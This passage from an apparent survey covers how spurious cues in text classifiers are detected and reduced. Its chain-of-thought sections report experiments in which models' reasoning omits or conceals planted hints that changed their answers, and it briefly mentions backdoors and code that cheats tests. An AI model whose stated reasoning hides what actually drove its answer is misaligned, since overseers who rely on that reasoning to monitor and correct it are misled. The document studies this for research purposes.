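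All the scores were above 50%, so every kind of explanation contained some information about the cue. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate with salience maps, even for images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class linked to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person, though they did not test this with participants.

This result is compatible with the findings of Adebayo and colleagues, because a trained classifier can detect a pattern in explanations that a human reader misses. However, the method does not give the developer a way to find an unknown cue, because the classifier was trained on 140 networks, half of which relied on the cue it had to detect. A developer building such a classifier for a sentiment model would have to choose a cue in advance, plant it and fine-tune dozens of models. Cardozo and colleagues trained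 a separate classifier for each cue and do not report whether one trained on squares could recognise a network that relies on stripes.

Even a detector that worked on new cues would show only that something was wrong, not which feature was responsible. It might also respond to other effects of the altered training data. Extracted concepts should have been useless on dSprites images without the cue, but the classifier was right 58% to 65% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues have no clear explanation for this result.

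### What people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the other. The table gives the median ratings.

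| Explanation shown | No warning: normal model | No warning: spurious model | Warning: normal model | Warning: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, and that only concept activation led people to reject the spurious model when they had one. The median ratings are slightly more favourable to the explanations. Without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad or concept activation rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. These two explanations apparently raised some doubt, but the spurious model still got a 3, the middle of the scale, which would not stop anyone from using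 it. Participants who saw influential images gave both models the same middling rating.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a much smaller study on text, with nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. The researchers planted three kinds of cue in IMDB reviews. They inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive reviews, replaced names in positive reviews with one of six common first names, or made male pronouns appear only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones. In the test reviews, the cues no longer predicted the label.

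Each student did three tasks, each with a different kind of cue and a different explanation method. In each task, they saw ten misclassified reviews and had to name the words that had caused the errors. They could also type in their own texts and see how the model classified them.

| Explanation shown | Cues identified | Texts tried on the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
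| Integrated gradients on the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Whole training reviews were nearly useless, and most students gave up on them early. Training-feature attribution, which highlights words inside the influential reviews, did best, but with only nine people, its lead over integrated gradients is weak evidence that it is the better method. The random pairing may also have given one method easier cues. The students who saw training-feature attribution tried more texts on the model, which may explain part of their success. A fourth condition, where students could try out texts but saw no explanation, would have shown how much the highlighting added.

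The students also had an easier task than a developer would. They knew that a shortcut existed and that it consisted of particular words, and they saw only reviews that the model had misclassified. They still missed more than half of the cues, even with the best method.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A developer can ask a language model, but not BERT, to explain its answer in words. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text included the features the model used, a developer could find a shortcut by reading it.

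Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this test in 2023. They used biased prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The bias changed the models' answers to new questions, but the stated reasoning did not mention it.

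In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length. As Young reports, they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning was not necessarily more complete.

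Young repeated the test with 12 openly available models and 498 questions. He recorded each model's answer without a hint, then added a hint pointing to a wrong answer and kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to that answer. He used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size hardly predicted how often its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

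These rates depend heavily on how they are counted. Young used a second procedure that searched the reasoning for typical phrases, then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Sonnet judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You selected this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
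| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the highest rate by the phrase search and the second-lowest by the Sonnet judge. The phrase search accepts any remark about what the professor believes, even if the model argues for the answer as though it had worked it out alone. The Sonnet judge checks whether the conclusion rests on the hint. For a developer looking for an unknown shortcut, a passing mention may be enough, because it gives them a candidate to test by editing the prompt.

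Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice the earlier 39%. He suggests the difference may be due to his more explicit hints, changes in the model and his judge's broader criterion. Neither figure is therefore a fixed property of the model.

The reasoning also mentioned the hint far more often than the final answer did. In a keyword count, which is less precise, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A developer who reads only the answers would miss most mentions of the hint.

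### Simple hints and hints that need working out

Some hints are too complicated for a model to use without writing down intermediate steps. Emmons and colleagues proposed in 2025 that such hints will show up in the model's reasoning, and tested the idea on Google's Gemini models. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each model, they picked 60 science questions it usually answered correctly. The simple hint was a wrong answer in the metadata around the question. The complex hint was a rule, such as an arithmetic expression, from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer.

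They measured how often a model gave the planted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it gave that answer with no hint. The subtraction corrects for chance, which Young's procedure does not do. With the simple hint, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was close to zero for most models. The largest exception, 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B, came from a different type of complex hint and is not directly comparable.

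Models often wrote out the steps even when they did not need to. Dhoot and colleagues checked which hints each model could decode without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, could do most of the multi-digit multiplications this way. But the rate at which models followed a complex hint without mentioning it was at most 30% for every combination of model and hint type. The experiment cannot show whether a model that ignored a complex hint was unable to decode it or just less likely to follow it.

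The cues in sentiment and toxicity data resemble the simple hint. A model can read "3/10" or recognise an actor's name without writing out a calculation, so its reasoning need not mention these cues.

Training also affects whether a model mentions a hint. Dhoot and colleagues tested four published stages of the OLMo-3 model. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model followed hints most often but also acknowledged this most often, and its responses often noted that its own result conflicted with the planted one. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed hints less often but was more likely to conceal them. Its responses tended to build an argument toward the planted answer and present it as original reasoning. These results come from one family of models.

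How often a model's reasoning acknowledges a cue also depends on where the cue appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 models with cues in the user's message and cues in text returned by a software tool. In 12 of the models, the reasoning acknowledged an implicit cue from the user more often than an explicit one from the tool. A model that often acknowledges hints in the user's message may therefore acknowledge cues in a retrieved document less often.

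*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted the cause in the model's reasoning by inserting a fragment that told it to leave an expected name, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some fragments gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others gave an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. As the title indicates, the fragments changed the answers, but the models did not disclose their influence.

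### Whether silence makes the reasoning false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that planted-hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with false ones, because a written explanation has to leave things out and the hint may be one of them. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning texts did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then examined whether those texts still contributed to the answer.

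One test replaced the model's reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%. Another test trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that the researchers could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

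They also separated two routes by which a hint could affect an answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given the prompt $x$ and the reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the hint and the reasoning that the model wrote in response to it. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% without the hint, 40% when the hint appears only in the prompt, and 35% when the model sees the original prompt without the hint, together with the reasoning it wrote when it had the hint. The direct effect is 30 points and the indirect effect is 25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three datasets, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

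This is good evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer, but it does not make the text more useful for finding the hint. If the professor's opinion leads a model to write a fluent argument for the wrong answer, pasting that argument into another prompt will make the wrong answer more likely. A reader still could not tell from the argument that a professor was involved.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is that models mention hints more often when they get more attempts. For a question with $n$ sampled texts that reach the hinted answer, $m$ of which mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one mention is

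$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With the professor hint, this rose to almost 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B at $k = 16$. The researchers take this rise as a sign that the model was aware of the professor every time but did not always write it down. The figure hardly rose in the small models with the metadata hint or with black squares marking the suggested answer.

The formula does not support this conclusion, because its value can never fall as $k$ grows. If each text independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, about 90% of selections of 16 would include a mention. If the chance for black squares were 0.1%, only 1.6% of selections of 16 would include one, and the curve would look flat. Both curves could therefore come from models that mention a hint at random, at different rates. The count of mentions is also uncertain, because only 36% of the mentions the judging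 model reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The tests with dots and forgotten steps gave similar results when the researchers kept only texts without any of the hint's words.

Repeated sampling could still help a developer, because one explanation out of 16 that mentions a suspicious feature is enough to suggest an experiment. This would rarely work with the small models for black squares, which more closely resemble an unnoticed cue in a dataset.

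### Self-explanations of sentiment

Other tests need no planted hint, because they check an explanation against the model's own later answers. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), the model lists the words whose removal would make a text's sentiment impossible to determine. The researchers replace those words with "REDACTED" and ask the same model to classify the text again. If it can still tell the sentiment, the list was not faithful. In a variant from *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), the model blanks out the words itself.

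Such a test could expose a model that cites "superb" when it relied on the 9/10 at the end of the review, because deleting the word would leave the score in place. But like other deletion tests, it can mislead when a text contains more than one clue that is enough on its own to produce the prediction.

Redaction results are also hard to interpret when there are only two labels. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that hiding the entire text changed the label in only half of cases. Gemma-2B, the smallest of its three models, classified every fully hidden text as negative. A label that stays the same after redaction may therefore reflect the model's default guess rather than the remaining words.

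The same work asked models to rewrite a text to change its sentiment. For the two larger models, Gemma-7B and Llama 3-8B, at least 94% of the rewrites changed the predicted label. This shows that the models can write a text that they classify differently, but when a rewrite changes both a review's prose and its score, we can't tell which change mattered. Ross and colleagues' edits to IMDB reviews were more informative when they changed only the score.

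A model can also quote a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, from the prompt, which it can't do with a learned shortcut. In ActorCorr, the link between Nicolas Cage and negative reviews existed only in the training data, so a review contains the name but not the link. A direct test would fine-tune a chat model on such reviews, swap the names in new ones, and ask the model for its reason whenever the prediction changed. The test should include a second model trained without the planted names, since a model might cite an actor simply because actors are a plausible topic in a film review.

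## Reducing reliance on a known shortcut

Once a developer knows which cue a classifier relies on, the simplest remedy is to delete that cue from the texts. This works for a made-up token but rarely for a natural cue. A moderation system has to classify comments that contain the word "gay", because some of them are abusive. Most remedies therefore leave the cue in place and weaken its link with the label by changing the training data, the training method or the finished model.

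### Judging a remedy by its worst group

Average accuracy is a poor measure of success because relying on a shortcut can raise it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 comments in a test set contain the word "gay", and 60 of those 100 are toxic. The invented counts below compare a classifier before and after it learns to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

| Group | Comments | Correct before | Correct after |
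|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, without the word | 800 | 760 (95%) | 760 (95%) |
| Toxic, without the word | 100 | 70 (70%) | 70 (70%) |
| Harmless, with the word | 40 | 30 (75%) | 20 (50%) |
| Toxic, with the word | 60 | 42 (70%) | 57 (95%) |
| **All** | **1,000** | **902 (90.2%)** | **907 (90.7%)** |

The classifier catches 15 more toxic comments and wrongly flags 10 more harmless ones. Average accuracy rises by half a percentage point, while worst-group accuracy falls from 70% to 50%.

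Reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut can lower its average accuracy while raising its worst-group accuracy. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on Civil Comments in the ordinary way and measured 92.6% average accuracy and 59.0% worst-group accuracy. After they retrained its last layer, average accuracy fell to 91.0% and worst-group accuracy rose to 71.8%.

Worst-group figures also depend on how researchers define the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava use 16, one for each combination of two labels and eight identities. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also reports results for a coarser version with four groups, which records only whether a comment mentions any of the identities. Merging the identities can hide the identity on which the classifier does worst, so results from the two versions can't be compared.

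### Adding and rewriting training texts

Dixon and colleagues added harmless texts containing identity terms to the Wikipedia comments. If $T$ of the $N$ comments with a term are toxic, lowering the toxic share to $\pi$ takes

$$\frac{T}{\pi} - N$$

extra harmless texts. By their published percentages, about 370 of the 640 comments with "gay" were toxic. Bringing that share down to the dataset's average of 9.6% would take about 3,200 new texts. They used passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, and reduced the bias without making the classifier worse overall.

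The method requires a list of the affected terms and does not help with terms missing from it. The new texts can also introduce another cue if their style differs from that of the comments. For example, a classifier trained with added encyclopaedia articles might learn that formal prose about gay people is harmless and still flag "I am a gay man".

Counterfactual augmentation adds rewritten versions of existing texts to the training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had crowd workers reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews, changing no more of the text than necessary. A director's name that appears in both versions of a review then occurs once with each label, so it no longer predicts either.

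The gradient of a simple logistic classifier shows why this works. At the start of training, when all weights are zero, a pair of reviews changes the weight of feature $j$ in proportion to

$$x_j^{\text{positive}} - x_j^{\text{negative}}.$$

When an editor rewrites a text to reverse its label, the unchanged words appear under both labels, so their contributions cancel. This affects useful features as well as shortcuts. If an editor changes "a wonderful film that I watched twice" to "a dreadful film that I watched twice", the classifier can learn from the adjectives, but the pair makes "watched twice" look uninformative, although people seldom rewatch films they hate.

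In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2022) found that counterfactual pairs can keep a model from learning useful features that the editors did not change. As with balancing every word, the data loses reasonable default assumptions along with misleading ones. Editors do not have to label the cue, but they must leave it unchanged. If they change 9/10 to 2/10 whenever they reverse a review, the rating still predicts the label as well as before.

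### Paraphrasing and grammar correction

Automatic rewriting might remove stray tokens without anyone having to identify them. Mateos Salles and colleagues tested this on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They inserted a token linked to the label into every training review, had a language model paraphrase the reviews, and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the result. Inserting tokens into clean test reviews then pushed the predictions away from the correct labels for 18.8% of reviews, compared with 50.1% when the training reviews were not paraphrased.

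The improvement may be larger than it looks. If one token is added to every test review and completely controls the classifier, the classifier is wrong on the half of the reviews that belong to the other class, which matches the 50.1%. DistilBERT trained on clean reviews was wrong on 20.3% of the test set, so if the measure counts every wrong answer, most of the remaining 18.8% could be mistakes unrelated to the token.

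Names and numbers were harder to remove. One paraphrase turned a review with a stray "Argentina" at the end into a review of a biographical film about Argentina. In a separate test with names and numbers, Mistral-7B kept "Shakespeare" in 82% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The researchers then picked eight combinations of tokens and paraphrasing models in which more than 75% of the tokens survived, and found that inserting misleading tokens succeeded for 62% to 85% of test reviews. Rates above 50% suggest that this test used a misleading token for each class, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier 50.1%.

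Gemma-7B kept few of the tokens, but often because it produced fragments such as "Explanation:" instead of a paraphrase, so a low survival rate does not always mean that paraphrasing worked. Grammar correction was much less effective than paraphrasing, which is unsurprising because correction programs are designed to preserve a writer's words. Two such programs left about 74% to 95% of the tokens in place, and a pipeline combining them left 70% to 87%.

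In the abstract of the November 2025 version of their paper, Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that no existing checker or preprocessor can clean a dataset. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, a related workshop abstract, instead calls paraphrasing a partial defence against easy injected tokens, which fits the results better. Neither abstract describes a remedy for natural cues, such as an actor's name or a score in a film review, because a good paraphrase should keep them.

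Paraphrasing can also damage the training data. DistilBERT's accuracy on original reviews fell from 79.7% to 76.1% when it trained on clean reviews that a language model had paraphrased. A larger Snowflake model lost no accuracy, but DialoGPT, a model built for conversation, fell from 78.7% to 59.4%.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a classifier can make up for errors in a small group with gains in a large one. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). If group $g$ has $n_g$ training texts, the objective is

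$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L$ is the loss on one text. In the example with 1,000 comments, the average favours the second classifier. The worst-group objective would favour the first, provided that the losses follow the error rates.

The algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and updates it after every batch:

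$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

Here $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ sets how quickly the weights change. Suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With $\eta = 1$, their weights become 0.27 and 0.73, so the second group has more influence on the next training step. To assign texts to groups, the developer must know whether each training text contains the cue.

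### Retraining only the last layer

Labelling the cue in a smaller set of texts can be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that an ordinary classifier often represents the useful features well but weights them badly in its last layer. They keep the other layers fixed and fit a new logistic classifier to the representations those layers produce, using equal numbers of texts from each group.

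Ravuru and Srivastava replaced the human labels with short pieces of code. They had a language model propose patterns, each written as a yes-or-no test, such as whether a comment contains certain words. They kept patterns that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then edited each pattern out of some comments to check that the classifier's predictions changed. They used the remaining tests to sort the training comments into groups.

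The table shows worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments with groups based on these patterns, averaged over three runs.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model on balanced groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Worst-group loss with a penalty on cue directions | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% |
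| Erasing cue directions | 65.4% | 64.6% |

Product of experts trains the classifier together with a simple model that receives only the cues, so learning what the cues already predict does little to reduce the training loss. Another method erases the cue directions from the classifier's internal representation, much like removing features from a sparse autoencoder.

Last-layer retraining was the best method for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava compare its 71.8% with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported using human labels. Because the two results come from different papers, the comparison shows that the automatic groups are competitive with human labels, but not that they are better.

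Weaker reliance on identity terms may explain only part of the gain. Ravuru and Srivastava based the groups on the ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information, all of which were insults that named no identity. Retraining the last layer on those groups still raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 64.8%, though with a standard deviation of 6.9 points between runs. Making the groups equal in size also balances toxic and harmless comments, which alone may make the classifier better at recognising abuse.

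Worst-group accuracy also does not show which kind of error a remedy reduces. With product of experts, it was 66.0% using groups based on discovered patterns and 69.3% using groups based on insults. But the classifier using discovered patterns was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, and less accurate on toxic ones. A site worried about silencing people might prefer that classifier despite its lower score.

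The same procedure found no shortcuts in sentiment classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava were able to test five word patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and removing any of these patterns while preserving the sentiment did not affect the predictions. Retraining the last layer on groups based on the IMDB patterns left accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.9% compared with 92.1%. IMDB classifiers can still have other shortcuts, such as quoted ratings.

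### Robust models without cue labels

Zhou, Tang and colleagues tested three methods on their planted words, styles and topics. AFR tries to infer the difficult group from the model's own errors. It trains BERT until it overfits, then retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the model predicts badly. A2R and CR are rationale models, which try to select the relevant part of each text, and A2R selects whole sentences.

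None of the three resisted every type of cue. The table gives macro F1 averaged over the twelve tests.

| Model | Ordinary test | Anti-correlated test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| AFR | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| CR | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| A2R | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Zhou, Tang and colleagues judge robustness by how much a model's score drops from the ordinary tests to the anti-correlated ones, which makes CR and A2R look much better than BERT. But on average, both scored lower than BERT even on the anti-correlated tests. Much of their apparent robustness comes from lower scores on the ordinary tests.

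A2R did have one clear success, on Yelp reviews where the cue was a sentence naming a country or city. It scored 0.50 on the anti-correlated test, compared with 0.32 for BERT. The whole cue was in one sentence, which A2R could leave out. When the cue was a writing style that ran through the entire review, Shakespeare's or Hemingway's, A2R could not leave it out and scored only 0.13.

AFR probably failed for a different reason. A method that gives more weight to counterexamples can do little when the most important ones are missing, such as one-star reviews containing "honestly". Reweighting has a better chance on Civil Comments, which has many harmless comments that mention identities.

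Methods that train without cue labels may still need them to choose settings. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) therefore records separately whether each method uses group labels in the training data, the validation data or both. A developer with no group labels cannot measure worst-group accuracy, so they cannot tell which version of a model is best.

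### Trimming what fine-tuning changed

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, reduce reliance on a cue after fine-tuning, without further training. They subtract each original weight matrix from its fine-tuned version to get the update $\Delta W$, and use singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple components, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

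The method then keeps only the largest components and adds them back to the original weights. The hypothesis is that the large components mostly carry the task and the small ones mostly carry the shortcut.

The experiments covered three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. On Civil Comments, the method reduced the smallest Qwen model's accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 68%, while lowering accuracy by less than 2 points. That is about a threefold reduction, although the abstract gives the improvement as up to fivefold. Keeping random components or only the smallest ones worked less well, so the order of the components matters.

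The method trims the weights without cue labels. But Sun and Troitskii chose how much to trim by finding the amount that reduced the gap the most, and measuring the gap requires labels. The 68% figure is therefore what a developer might achieve with a labelled validation set, and it could be somewhat optimistic for new data.

An experiment with a planted cue shows the limits of the method. Sun and Troitskii added a marker to the start of every negative review in the IMDB training set and to none of the positive ones. On a test set where the marker was independent of the label, the fine-tuned Qwen model was 51% accurate, compared with about 88% before fine-tuning. Keeping 5% of the components restored accuracy to 87%, but mostly by undoing the fine-tuning.

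The marker was enough to predict every training label, but the reviews still contained their prose, so the paper's description of the marker as the only signal the model could learn is not quite right. Since the original model could already classify the reviews, a developer would have done better not to fine-tune it on this data.

### Telling the model to use the cue

Inoculation prompting trains a model on prompts that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then omits that instruction when the model is in use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt included a review and a list of the subjects it mentioned, such as food, service or ambiance.

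The researchers selected training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4 and all others had a score of 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this pattern in the test set, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. To inoculate the model, they added a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" to every training prompt.

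Over at least ten training runs, the best of six such instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Even the worst did substantially better than training the model normally and warning it at test time that scores do not depend on the category. An instruction about food or shoe size helped much less, so the benefit did not come only from using different prompts in training and testing. The method also helped when food was the cue and the prompts did not list the subjects.

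The proposed explanation is that a model already following the instruction has little left to learn about the cue. Let $b$ be its reliance on the cue before training with a normal prompt, $s$ its reliance before training with the instruction, and $t$ the level of reliance that the training data rewards. If training reaches that level and a share $k$ of the change carries over to normal prompts, the final reliance with a normal prompt is

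$$b + k\,(t - s).$$

Suppose reliance runs from 0 to 100, with $b = 10$, $t = 90$ and $k = 1$. An irrelevant instruction leaves $s$ at 10, so the model ends at 90. An instruction that raises $s$ to 80 leaves only 10 points to learn, so the model ends at 20.

This account predicts that instructions which make the untrained model rely more on the cue will protect it better. In the restaurant experiment, the correlation between reliance and protection was 0.90. A developer can therefore compare instructions before fine-tuning. But Wichers and colleagues present the formula as a rough approximation, and the correlation was only 0.57 in two other experiments, on flattery and on code written to cheat tests.

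Unlike reweighting, inoculation can work without counterexamples or a cue label for each text. It worked even though no training review contradicted the link between ambiance and high scores. However, the developer must know the cue well enough to describe it, and the model must be able to follow the description, which rules out BERT. Adding the instruction to data without the spurious correlation caused no significant loss of accuracy, so a developer who only suspects a cue can try it with little risk.

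Tan, Woodruff and colleagues developed the same technique at the same time, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). According to Wichers and colleagues, that work found that the technique also protects against backdoors. But inoculation does not remove the shortcut from the model. When Wichers and colleagues prompted their inoculated model at test time with the statement that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher, it relied on the cue more than a model trained without the inoculation instruction.
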